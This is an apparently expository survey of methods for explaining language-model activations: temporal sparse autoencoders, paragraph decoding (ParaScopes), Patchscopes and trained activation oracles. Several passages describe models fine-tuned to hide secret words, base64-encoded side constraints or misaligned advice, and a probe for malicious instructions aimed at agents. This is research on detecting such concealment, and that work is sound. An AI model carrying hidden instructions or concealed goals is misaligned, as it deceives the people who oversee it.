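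Better excerpts and scores cannot help if the SAE has no feature for the property. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training objective discourages the SAE from learning such features. The objective adds up a separate sparsity penalty for each token, which is mathematically the same as assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the next. But in the activations they measured, up to 80% of the variance at a token could be expressed through the activations of the preceding 500 tokens.

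Bhalla and colleagues changed the objective. They started from the assumption that meaning changes slowly over a text and syntax quickly, and divided the features into a high-level group (20%) and a low-level group (80%). Their Temporal SAE minimizes

L = L_H + L_L + αL_contr

L_H = ‖x_t − (W_H f_H(x_t) + b)‖²

L_L = ‖x_t − (W f(x_t) + b)‖²

where f_H contains only the high-level features and α is 1. L_H makes the high-level features reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and L_L makes the low-level ones supply what is missing. The contrastive term acts on the high-level features alone. If z_t is their list of values at token t, it is

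L_contr = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾)]

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. Here s is cosine similarity, and i and j run over N pairs of neighboring tokens from the training texts. The numerator rewards similarity between neighbors, while the denominator penalizes similarity to tokens from the other pairs. Without the denominator, the features could satisfy the objective by never changing at all.

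Bhalla and colleagues tested the split on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with many subjects. Probes on the Temporal SAE's features predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, clearly better than probes on ordinary SAE features. They were only slightly less accurate on parts of speech. Replacing the contrastive term with a simple penalty on change lowered accuracy in Pythia-160M, a small research model, by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question. In a text spliced from a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, the most active features changed at the joins, although some stayed active in later, unrelated parts.

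In these experiments, the "semantic" label is the subject of an exam question and the "syntactic" label is the part of speech, so neither covers discourse relations. The loss may even discourage features for these relations, because it favors features that distinguish one text from another, and concessions occur in texts of every kind. In an invented example, if the similarity is 0.9 between neighboring tokens and 0.1 across two unrelated passages, the loss for each passage is log(1 + e^(0.1−0.9)) ≈ 0.37. If both passages contain a concession and a shared feature raises the similarity across them to 0.5, the loss rises to log(1 + e^(0.5−0.9)) ≈ 0.51. A feature for the topic does not raise the loss this way as long as the topics differ. The reconstruction terms may outweigh this effect if the concession feature explains enough variance.

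The more persistent features did not receive better descriptions. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE and both ordinary SAEs all scored 0.83 on a test in which a language model sorts examples by the description, and on Pythia the Temporal SAE scored slightly lower. One Temporal SAE feature, "transition words and phrases", sounds like a discourse feature and was more active in the rejected answers of a dataset where people chose between two chatbot replies. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this difference to the length of the rejected answers, which averaged 49 tokens against 38.

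### Learned persistence and story events

Dividing the features in advance does not guarantee that the two groups will behave differently. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference between the high-level and low-level features in how long their signals lasted. On Pythia, the high-level features changed more from token to token than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had measured the reverse (0.09 against 0.17). On Gemma, the two papers' figures agreed.

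Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a state

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

where a_j(t) is its activation at the current token and λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 1. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. With λ_j = 0.9, a token's contribution fades to half after about seven tokens, and with 0.99 after about 69. Most features turned out fast, but a small number were slow. Compared with the fast features, the slow ones were active more often at punctuation and conjunctions and less often at nouns.

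The experiments mostly concerned topics, although this is where one would expect a model to integrate information about a sentence or signal a relation. Luo and colleagues found that a probe on the slowest features predicted the current exam subject nearly as well as a probe on features they had selected using the subject labels. They also showed that features persist longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Those sequences lack both a consistent topic and discourse structure, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Shuffling the sentences within each document would largely preserve the topic but break many of the relations.

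One of their experiments tested for more than topic. They trained a probe to recognize that a text contained a malicious instruction to an AI agent, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. The slow features retained a clearer signal than the fast features or those of ordinary SAEs. Such information about earlier text matters for interpreting what follows, but the probe needed labels to find it.

Slow features were again harder to describe. On Gemma, their descriptions scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast features. Luo and colleagues scored the activation a_j(t) rather than the accumulated state, so these scores don't measure how well a phrase can describe what a slow feature retains.

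Lubana and colleagues come closer to narrative structure. Their Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder for what is new:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

where D contains the feature directions, z_p,t is the predictable code and z_n,t the novel one. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on z_n,t alone. They tested it on 50 stories that GPT-5 had written with clear event boundaries. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens within an event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes showed little such structure and mostly grouped tokens by word.

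The similarities show where one event ends and another begins, but not whether the first caused the second. The boundaries may also coincide with changes of place or vocabulary. Lubana and colleagues propose automatic description only for the novel code, which behaves much like an ordinary SAE, so the part that follows the events has no description in words. Luo and colleagues add that the attention module reconstructs activations less accurately than their own method and needs about a billion parameters, compared with 16,000 extra parameters for theirs.

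### Whether a list can express a relation

Suppose an SAE had ideal features with accurate descriptions, and the list at the full stop after [3] in the night-bus passage was "public transport, opinion writing, night work, concession, evidence". Every item would be correct, but the same list would also fit a passage in which the cleaners' hours counted against the bus, or one in which the writer conceded the point about the cleaners and gave the empty seats as evidence. A relation connects two things, often in a particular direction, whereas a feature contributes only a number at one position. The list can be used to partly check a free-text explanation of the same activation, but it can't show which sentence supports which.

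A single feature could do somewhat better if its description referred to the neighboring text. For example, "answers the objection in the previous sentence" is a property of the current position, but it also expresses a relation and identifies the other argument by its location. Many PDTB relations hold between adjacent sentences, so a modest number of such features might cover them. The support that [3] gives to [1] is harder to capture this way because another sentence lies between them, and "supports an earlier claim" doesn't specify which claim. A separate feature for every combination of claim and reason would remove the ambiguity, but there are far too many combinations for any dictionary.

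None of these studies looked for a feature of this relational kind, and none reports one with a tested description. They do support the idea that features can represent properties that hold over a span, mainly its topic and perhaps its style. If someone reads the list for [3] and writes "the cleaners' need for the bus answers the point about empty seats", that person has inferred the link between the two sentences, and the model may not have made it.

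## Decoding the next paragraph from one internal state

Prose can state relations that a list of features leaves out. The simplest way to get prose from an activation is to insert the activation into a language model and have the model generate text. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) applied this method and one other to a model's internal state at a paragraph break to reconstruct the paragraph the model was about to generate.

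### Inserting an activation into another prompt

The idea comes from two methods that mostly explained words and facts. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run a model on a source prompt and save one activation h. They then run the same model, or a more capable one, on a different target prompt and overwrite an activation there:

h̄ ← f(h)

Here h̄ is the activation at a chosen position and layer of the second run, and f is a mapping that often leaves h unchanged. The model continues the target prompt from that point. If the prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and h replaces the activation at X, the model should write about whatever h represents. For example, at the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, those from later layers produced text about the Great Depression, and only those from still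 later layers produced text about Alexander.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, did much the same with Llama 2 70B. They put five placeholder tokens in a prompt to summarize the message, then overwrote the placeholders with the activation. To test more than single facts, they generated descriptions of game worlds in which a series of actions changes the state of various objects. They took the activation at an object's last mention and had the model choose between two possible states. It was right about 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, which matched a probe trained on 100 examples.

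In both methods, the model may add things that the activation does not contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that nothing more from the source prompt can enter after the insertion, but that the remaining computation can still contribute information of its own. An activation that represents only Mount Everest might produce the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Chen and colleagues therefore score each token t_i of the output by how much the activation raised its probability:

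relevancy(t_i) = P(t_i | I, t_<i, h) − P(t_i | I, t_<i)

where I is the prompt and t_<i is the output so far. "Everest" should get a high score here, whereas "attraction" is about as likely without h once the model has written "popular tourist".

### The double-newline experiment

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They had Gemma 2 9B write about one topic and then, after a double newline, about another. They used 20 pairs of topics and 50 texts for each pair. They saved the activations at the double newline in every layer, inserted them at the double newline of an otherwise empty prompt, and had the model write a paragraph from there.

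To compare this paragraph with the original second paragraph, they turned both into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and measured the cosine distance, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The average distance was 0.214. Paragraphs generated from the empty prompt without the inserted activations had a distance of 0.973.

This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because inserting the final layer's activation reveals the paragraph's first token. For a fairer baseline, the researchers added the original paragraph's first token to the empty prompt, which reduced the distance to 0.616. Adding the first two tokens reduced it to 0.303, only somewhat worse than the result from the inserted activations.

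The first two tokens of a paragraph can reveal much about its topic. All three original openings that Pochinkov and colleagues quote begin with the name of the topic, for example "Alternative energy storage is now". They also informally tried more complex topics, with worse results. When the topic was recent findings in astrophysics, the model wrote about artificial intelligence all three times.

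### Two ways to decode a paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues used a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and more varied texts. Gemma 2 27B turned pieces of educational web pages into writing prompts that specified a type of document, a title, the topics to cover and a length. Llama then wrote up to a million texts from these prompts, containing about ten million paragraphs in total. Paragraphs were defined as the text between double newlines, so some are only headings.

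The Continuation ParaScope repeats the 2024 procedure and requires no training. The researchers save the whole residual stream at the paragraph break, insert it into a blank prompt that contains only a start marker and a double newline, and have Llama generate up to 128 tokens.

The other decoder, the TAE ParaScope, uses a text autoencoder called SONAR. SONAR's encoder turns a short text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from Llama's internal state to the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph:

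v̂ = W r̃

r̃ contains the outputs of the attention and MLP components in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers, with each number rescaled to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. They fitted W on 100,000 examples. For a new text, they compute v̂ at the paragraph break and pass it to SONAR's decoder, which writes the paragraph. Llama writes none of it, so the output can contain patterns from SONAR and the training paragraphs as well as information from Llama's state.

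### A scale in revealed tokens

A cosine similarity of 0.5 between a decoded paragraph and the real one is hard to interpret without baselines, so Pochinkov and colleagues used several. The lowest is text that Llama writes from the blank prompt alone. Regeneration, in which Llama gets the full context and writes the paragraph again, scores near the top but doesn't reach 1 because the model could have continued in more than one way. For the SONAR method, they also used auto-decoding, which encodes the real paragraph and decodes it again to measure what SONAR itself loses.

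For comparisons between these, they gave Llama the blank prompt plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph. They left out paragraphs where this would reveal more than half the text. A decoder's score can then be described in terms of revealed text, such as "about as good as seeing the first five tokens", which is easy to picture. This comparison also takes account of the next-token advantage from the 2024 experiment.

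| Measure | Blank prompt | Continuation | TAE | Revealed tokens | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (5 tokens) | 0.82 |
| BLEURT | 0.192 | 0.364 | 0.404 | 0.396 (5 tokens) | 0.619 |
| Related subject or closer | 4% | 43% | 76% | 51% (10 tokens) | 99% |
| At least minimal shared detail | – | 52% | 57% | 55% (5 tokens) | – |
| At least moderate shared detail | – | 15% | 3% | 17% (5 tokens) | 79% |

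BLEURT is a learned measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and GPT-4o-mini graded the last three rows against a rubric. The Continuation ParaScope covers about 37% of the gap in cosine similarity between the blank prompt and regeneration ((0.43 − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20)). The TAE ParaScope covers 56% and the five-token baseline 48%. In BLEURT, the figures are 40%, 50% and 48%, so the two measures roughly agree.

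The similarities in the table come from a Qwen3 embedding model. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with another model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and reports 0.33 for Continuation, 0.51 for TAE and 0.44 for five revealed tokens. The order is the same, but the Continuation ParaScope scores 0.11 below the five-token baseline instead of 0.07, so small differences on this scale mean little.

The scale is also uneven. The first five tokens reveal the topic of a real paragraph that begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is", but almost nothing about the topic of one that begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The ParaScopes mostly recover the subject, and a score equivalent to five tokens doesn't mean that the next five tokens can be read from the activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight positions ahead,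 and the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

### Subject and detail

By subject, the TAE ParaScope did far better than even ten revealed tokens. The threshold is lenient, though, since the rubric counts history and archaeology as related subjects. By detail, it almost always failed the stricter test, and the Continuation ParaScope came close to the five-token baseline. (The paper's wording suggests that the TAE score of 3% falls just short of the baseline's 17%, but this description fits only the Continuation score of 15%.)

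The paper's five randomly chosen samples illustrate these scores. In one, the real text describes a Canadian poetry conference held in Toronto in 2015. The TAE ParaScope produced text about a poetry conference held in Cologne in 2019, while the Continuation ParaScope produced a form letter about a conference, with blanks for the year, place and field. A linear regression might well behave like the TAE ParaScope. When it can't predict the details, it tends toward an average of the paragraphs that fit the subject, and SONAR's decoder then has to turn that average into specific text. Someone who read the output as an explanation of Llama's state would conclude that the state includes Cologne. This is confabulation, a claim in an explanation that is false of the text or unsupported by the activation.

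Some of the Continuation ParaScope's errors preserved the paragraph's role in the document but changed its topic. Where the real paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", it wrote a closing paragraph that began "In conclusion, the concept of 'nothingness'". Where the real one was a closing appeal about managing migraines, it wrote a closing appeal about sleep. The activations may have carried the role and lost the topic. But the final layer reveals the first token, and once the model has "In" and no context, "conclusion" is a likely next word. In another sample, the real paragraph began "In the meantime" and the Continuation ParaScope began with "Overall", so it does not always preserve the role either.

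### Outlines of whole documents

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode a whole document from the smaller Llama's state at the newline after the prompt, before the model had written anything. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters summarize each finished text in four or five bullet points, and they encoded the summary as a vector with SONAR. They then trained a linear map to predict this vector from the smaller model's state.

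GPT-4o-mini found at least a minor subject match in 61% of the decoded outlines and at least a moderate one in 54%, but at least minimal shared detail in only 24%. The paper compares this 24% with 52% for the TAE ParaScope, but its earlier results give 57% for TAE and 52% for Continuation. The outlines score much lower either way. The outline for a text on waterfowl of the Pacific Flyway is recognizable, with sections on Pacific waterfowl, habitats and conservation. For a text on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct small human species, the decoder produced "small-scale dinosaurs", and for one on student debt it repeated "Increased Expenditure" over a dozen times.

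These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the prompt already contains the title and the topics, so even a good outline could be a paraphrase of what the model had just read. This is called text inversion, which means recovering or guessing the input and describing that instead of what the model has worked out from it. Second, SONAR's designers built it for sentences rather than bulleted outlines. Pochinkov and colleagues report how well SONAR reproduces paragraphs, but not outlines. They conclude that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't store the plan in a linearly decodable form, and they lean toward the former. A third possibility is that the state contains an outline that SONAR cannot express.

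### Which layers and which positions

To find out which layers matter, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model to write about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. Later positions attend to the paragraph break separately in every layer, so the states inserted at different layers can come from different texts. The researchers combined the paragraph-break states up to layer K from one text with those above K from the other, inserted them into the blank prompt, and varied K to see which topic the model wrote about.

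Layers 0–25 shifted the similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25–35 shifted it by 0.15 to 0.25, and the output layer shifted it by about another 0.1, which the researchers attribute to the first token. The paper gives the sample size as 100 in one sentence and 64 in another. It also says the model has 42 layers, which fits Gemma 2 9B but not Llama 3.2 3B, so this result probably comes from a different model than the scores in the table. The finding that the relevant layers lie 60–80% of the way up is tentative because it is based on only one pair of topics.

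They used Gemma 2 9B to compare token positions, because Llama's tokenizer merges a full stop and the following double newline into one token. They applied the Continuation ParaScope at each position within ten tokens of the paragraph break and compared the output with the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as fairly myopic, planning a paragraph only when it reaches it.

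Information about the following paragraph could be present before the break despite the low value there, because the Continuation ParaScope produces only what the model would write next. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, that is the rest of the sentence.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced tokens near the paragraph break with a double newline and decoded from there. Five tokens before the real break, the similarity was 0.45, far above the usual 0.12. So the model seems to retrieve the second topic whenever it reads a paragraph break, even a premature one. Attention can copy the topic from the prompt. At the real break, the replacement changes nothing, so the two experiments should agree, but the similarities were 0.48 and 0.62. The paper does not explain this difference.

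### Decodability as a definition of planning

Pochinkov and colleagues say a model plans at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before the model writes it. With this definition, they avoid the question of whether models plan as people do. They acknowledge that a decoder may infer plans that are not there, and that failing to decode a plan does not rule one out.

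The first problem is serious because a decoder could succeed even if the state contained nothing about the next paragraph beyond its topic and its place in the document. Suppose Llama's state at a paragraph break recorded only "migraines" and "nearly finished". A map trained on 100,000 paragraphs could learn what closing paragraphs about health usually contain and produce a good match. Llama itself could do the same with the state inserted into a blank prompt. Relevancy scores like those of Chen and colleagues could show which words of a decoded paragraph depend on the inserted state, but not whether the state encodes earlier text or a prediction of later text.

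In fact, any record of the past will usually pass the test. The activations at a position are a fixed function of the text so far, so

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; X)

where F is the coming text, A the activations, X the text so far, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Activations can't contain more information about the future than the text already does. They can only make it easier to extract, because the model has done some of the work. The useful comparison is therefore with a predictor that has the same text but no access to the model's state. A blank prompt with a few revealed tokens is not such a predictor, since it lacks the preceding text.

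In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with stories. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story", which gives no plot to copy. A language model divided the stories into events, about 12 per story, and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the story's world, or a combination of these. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of one event to predict the labels of later ones.

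The probes did better than predictions based on how common each label is for at least four events ahead, which counts as planning by the decodability definition. Jung and colleagues also trained the same kind of predictor on general-purpose embeddings of the text so far. The probes significantly outperformed both main versions of this text-only predictor only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (the maximum is 1). A better text-only predictor might shrink that advantage further. The labels are also far coarser than a decoded paragraph, since they record that a relationship changes but not whose or how.

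Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal representation must cause the planned word or concept to appear and also shape the text leading up to it. For instance, a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the night-bus passage, an intention to recommend rejecting the cut would have to influence the choice of evidence in [3] as well as produce [4]. Hanna and Ameisen found that this ability grew with size in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, though even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead in a rhyming task.

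As for the second problem, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that six methods based on the residual stream missed planning in two small models. Jacopin detected the planning with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with sparse features. The outline results could be weak for a similar reason.

### Larger models

No one appears to have published a replication of ParaScopes on a larger model, so it is unclear whether the scores would rise with size. Related work suggests that even much larger models do not always use the information that can be decoded from their activations. Ma and Rui could decode planned rhymes at the line break in the largest models of three families, but replacing the activation there substantially redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

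Jung and colleagues found a similar split between prediction and control. They added the probe's direction for changes between characters to OLMo-3.1-32B's activations while it wrote. At the two highest strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, with some loss of quality. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, the same procedure gave no comparable control over Gemma 4 31B, although Gemma's events were the easiest to predict.

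### What a decoded paragraph explains

A decoded paragraph is an example of what might come next, and the reader has to work out which of its properties matter. Suppose that after the night-bus passage the model is about to answer the objection that the council has no money, but the decoder produces a paragraph giving another reason to keep the bus. The decoded paragraph would share its subject, tone and probably some details with the model's own continuation, so it would score well on the rubric even though it doesn't answer the objection. The rubric has items for coherence, structure, subject, entities, details, terminology and tone, but none for how the paragraph relates to the text before it.

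It would help to compare each decoded paragraph with the one before the break and with others from the same document. If it resembled those as closely as it resembled the real next paragraph, the activations may have carried only the document's topic. The experiments with two topics rule this out for their own texts, but there the prompt specified the change of topic. Sampling several continuations from the same state would also be more informative than sampling one. If 64 continuations all concluded an argument but differed in subject, it would be more plausible that their shared role came from the activations than that any single sentence did. Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 continuations in their layer and position tests, but in the layer test they kept only the best match to each reference, which shows what the state can produce but not how often.

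Even then, someone would have to read the samples and put into words what they have in common. Patchscopes and SelfIE could be more direct in principle, because their prompts can include a question, such as whether the next paragraph will support the last claim or qualify it. Neither tested such questions, and an ordinary language model isn't trained to answer questions about an inserted vector.

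## Models trained to answer questions about activations

Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about activations inserted into it by giving it many examples with known answers. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this task, which is also called LatentQA. Methods that skip this training, such as Patchscopes, give a model vectors unlike any it processed during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), fine-tuning addresses this mismatch, but what the model learns may not carry over to new kinds of activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a wider mix of training tasks and called the resulting models activation oracles.

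### Placeholders for activations

To question an oracle, a researcher first runs the target model on the text of interest and saves K activations v_1, …, v_K from one layer. The prompt for the oracle contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question. With the activations at the first three full stops of the night-bus passage, it might read:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the writer's position on the bus?

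The three separate question marks are the placeholders. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so its vectors have the same length as the saved ones. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholders' activations with the saved ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, replacement made activations grow too large during training, so they added the saved vectors instead, after the oracle's second layer:

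h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

Here h_i is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, and ‖·‖ is the magnitude of a vector. The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, and even differences between two activations, without separate calibration. It also discards the saved vector's magnitude, so the oracle can't use any information the model encodes in it.

After the insertion, the oracle's attention heads can combine the placeholders with each other and with the question. This helps with properties spread over a span, but it causes a problem for discourse relations because the oracle, like a person reading a list of features, may infer a link between two sentences when the target model represented none.

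### Questions with known answers

Nobody knows in advance what an activation represents, so Pan and colleagues supplied known content through instructions that give an assistant a persona, a goal or some other trait. They had a commercial language model write the instructions and matching questions and answers.

One example from this dataset is about an assistant's behavior over a whole conversation. The user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The assistant agrees, and the transcript ends after the user asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The training question is "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" The reference answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry.

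The oracle learns to produce this answer with the usual next-token loss:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | a_<t, q, H)

where θ stands for the oracle's trainable weights, H for the saved activations, q for the question and a_t for the tokens of the reference answer. To take invented numbers, suppose the oracle assigns "quantum" a probability of 0.5 with the activations and 0.001 without them. Reading the activations then lowers the loss on this token from 6.9 to 0.7. A word like "curiosity" may have a probability of 0.1 either way, because it suits almost any question about engaging a user. The oracle then learns to write it without any support from the activations.

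Text inversion could also explain the example, since an oracle that recovered the words "logical paradox" and "quantum mechanics" could compose the rest. As a partial safeguard, Karvonen and colleagues followed Pan and colleagues in varying which positions the activations come from. Some examples use activations only from the instruction, others only from the user's message, and others from both the message and the assistant's response. Without the instruction's positions, the oracle has to rely on what the target model's attention has carried from the instruction to later positions.

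*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that many LatentQA answers are hard to retrieve from the activations, which may reward guessing. The paper also objects that the questions are about details of a user's prompt instead of the model's own reasoning. For the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) into two parts and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first but plausibly answerable from the activations. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the average score on the paper's benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes.

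### Pretraining on the surrounding text

Because question-answer pairs are limited in number and variety, Karvonen and colleagues added a task that needs no labels. They trained the oracle to take activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens of a text and write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. In the variant called PastLens, the oracle receives one activation and reproduces up to 50 preceding tokens.

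Training on context prediction probably helps because it makes the oracle extract information from activations in every kind of text, so the question-answer pairs mainly have to teach it what to report. A comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 supports this. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle on 400,000 labeled examples and another on 400,000 examples of which 60% were context prediction and the rest labeled. The second did better on most measures, and an oracle trained on the full mixture of a million examples did better still.

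However, the task rewards the oracle for recovering the wording, so it also trains the oracle in text inversion. In the night-bus passage, the 50 tokens leading up to the last full stop would cover the whole text.

Bauer and colleagues have a similar concern. They point out that predicting the next tokens of a web page mostly requires knowledge of the earlier text, and that a falling training loss may reflect only surface statistics. They switched to text that the target model had written, hoping its activations would reveal more of its reasoning. The AObench score rose by only about 0.03.

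### Results for whole conversations and single facts

Pan and colleagues applied their trained decoder to relational facts, which are facts about a single subject, and to hidden system prompts, which set an assistant's persona for a whole conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles generalize further. They compared the oracles with earlier interpretability methods, mostly on target models fine-tuned to hold information that the prompt does not state openly.

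| Test | What the oracle has to report | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word the model hints at | Single fact | 21%, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| User gender | The gender the model assumes | Single fact | Better than earlier interpretability methods |
| Secret side constraint | A hidden instruction for the response | Whole response | 59%, against 52% |
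| PersonaQA | For example, a fictional person's favorite food | Single fact | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Held-out classification | For example, a text's topic or language | Whole text | Better than an untrained model, which was near chance |
| Misalignment audit | The field in which a model learned to give bad advice | The model's training | 2 out of 5, about the same as an earlier method |

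PersonaQA was designed as a test for text inversion. The prompt contains only a name, and the attributes are stored in the fine-tuned model's weights, so recovering the prompt does not reveal them. An earlier evaluation found that LatentQA models did no better than chance on it, within the margin of error. The 14% is therefore evidence that oracles can report something the target model adds to its input. It is hard to judge how good the result is, because linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

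The tests that rule out text inversion in this way are mainly about single facts. Topic and language are properties of a whole text, but a few recovered words would often be enough to identify them. The secret side constraint comes closest to ruling out text inversion for a property of a whole text. It is an instruction that governs the entire response, and it appears in the prompt only in base64, which the target model has learned to decode.

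The best number of activations also seems to depend on the property. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single activation worked better than the full sequence for identifying the Taboo word. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack (revise its line of reasoning). The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when the oracle received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored below 2.10 when asked with the full text.

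Of these tests, backtracking comes closest to measuring a discourse-level property, since it concerns the state of an argument and what comes next. The score is still low, and the argument is the model's own reasoning rather than a passage by someone else. Bauer and colleagues also found that supplying more activations made invented details rarer, roughly in proportion. This fits the idea that the relevant information is spread over many positions, though extra activations also give the oracle more text to reconstruct.

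### Reading another model's activations

An ordinary oracle explains only the model it was copied from or fine-tuned versions of that model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes how to use one decoder for activations from different models, called donors. Donors differ in vector length and in how they represent things, so a trained adapter A translates each activation h_i into a series of "soft tokens", which are vectors that the decoder receives at the start of its prompt in place of ordinary word embeddings.

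Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays fixed, and the adapter learns to make it reproduce the donor's entire input up to position i:

L_1 = −Σ_j log p(t_j | t_<j, A(h_i)), for j = 0, …, i

where the t_j are the input tokens. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder learn to answer questions, from "What was this person's profession?" to "What is the gist of this text?" A cheaper variant, adapter-only transfer, keeps the decoder's added weights from one donor and trains only a new adapter for the next.

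The training data come from 17 sources, including Wikipedia snippets, scientific abstracts, news and chat messages. They include 469,000 examples for the first stage and 950,000 question-answer pairs for the second. Each text is at most 64 tokens, which is long enough for the night-bus passage but not for a newspaper column.

The main comparison covers classification, fact retrieval and gist summarization, each from a single activation. These are the results for Qwen3-4B as the donor, in BERTScore, a measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference (higher is better, and negative values are possible):

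| Method | Classification | Single facts | Gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 |
| Same, adapter-only transfer from Llama | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.326 |
| LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.309 |
| Activation oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.270 |
| Patchscopes | −0.047 | −0.340 | −0.077 |

Only the gist task clearly concerns a whole passage. Training makes a large difference on this task, while the choice between the Universal Activation Verbalizer and LatentQA matters little. Scores for individual texts vary by about 0.2 in either direction. Using a different decoder barely changes the score. For gists from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, a Llama decoder scored 0.317 and a smaller Qwen decoder scored 0.319.

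These scores show that a single activation contains enough information to produce a rough summary of a short text, but not that the donor had computed the summary. The reference answers describe the text, and the first training stage consists of recovering the text from the activation, so that ability would be enough to score well. The paper calls the outputs a readout of recoverable information, not a causal or mechanistic explanation.

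A shared decoder would be useful for comparing how several models represent the same passage. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to pass activations from several models to a verbalizer built for Qwen2.5-7B. The outputs for one medical example describe a "health magazine" article for Qwen and Llama, a medical journal article for SmolLM2 and a newspaper piece for OLMo. These differences are hard to interpret because the models may represent the genre differently, or the adapters may have lost the details that distinguish a magazine from a journal. A classifier that had learned nine categories from the Qwen outputs was right on 85–94% of the outputs for other models, so the adapters mostly preserve the broad content.

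### Rewording, invention and ignored questions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how oracles fail. The paper is mainly about models that describe an activation without being asked a question, but it also covers oracles trained for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these oracles started from the describing models, and others from PastLens training on 16,000 to 3 million sequences. All then learned to answer questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset. The PastLens oracles were often about as good as the others and took less compute to train.

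However, simple wording changes raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. In a test about an assistant's reasons for its answer, one version of the question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version includes a possible reason, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from that hint rather than from the phrasing.

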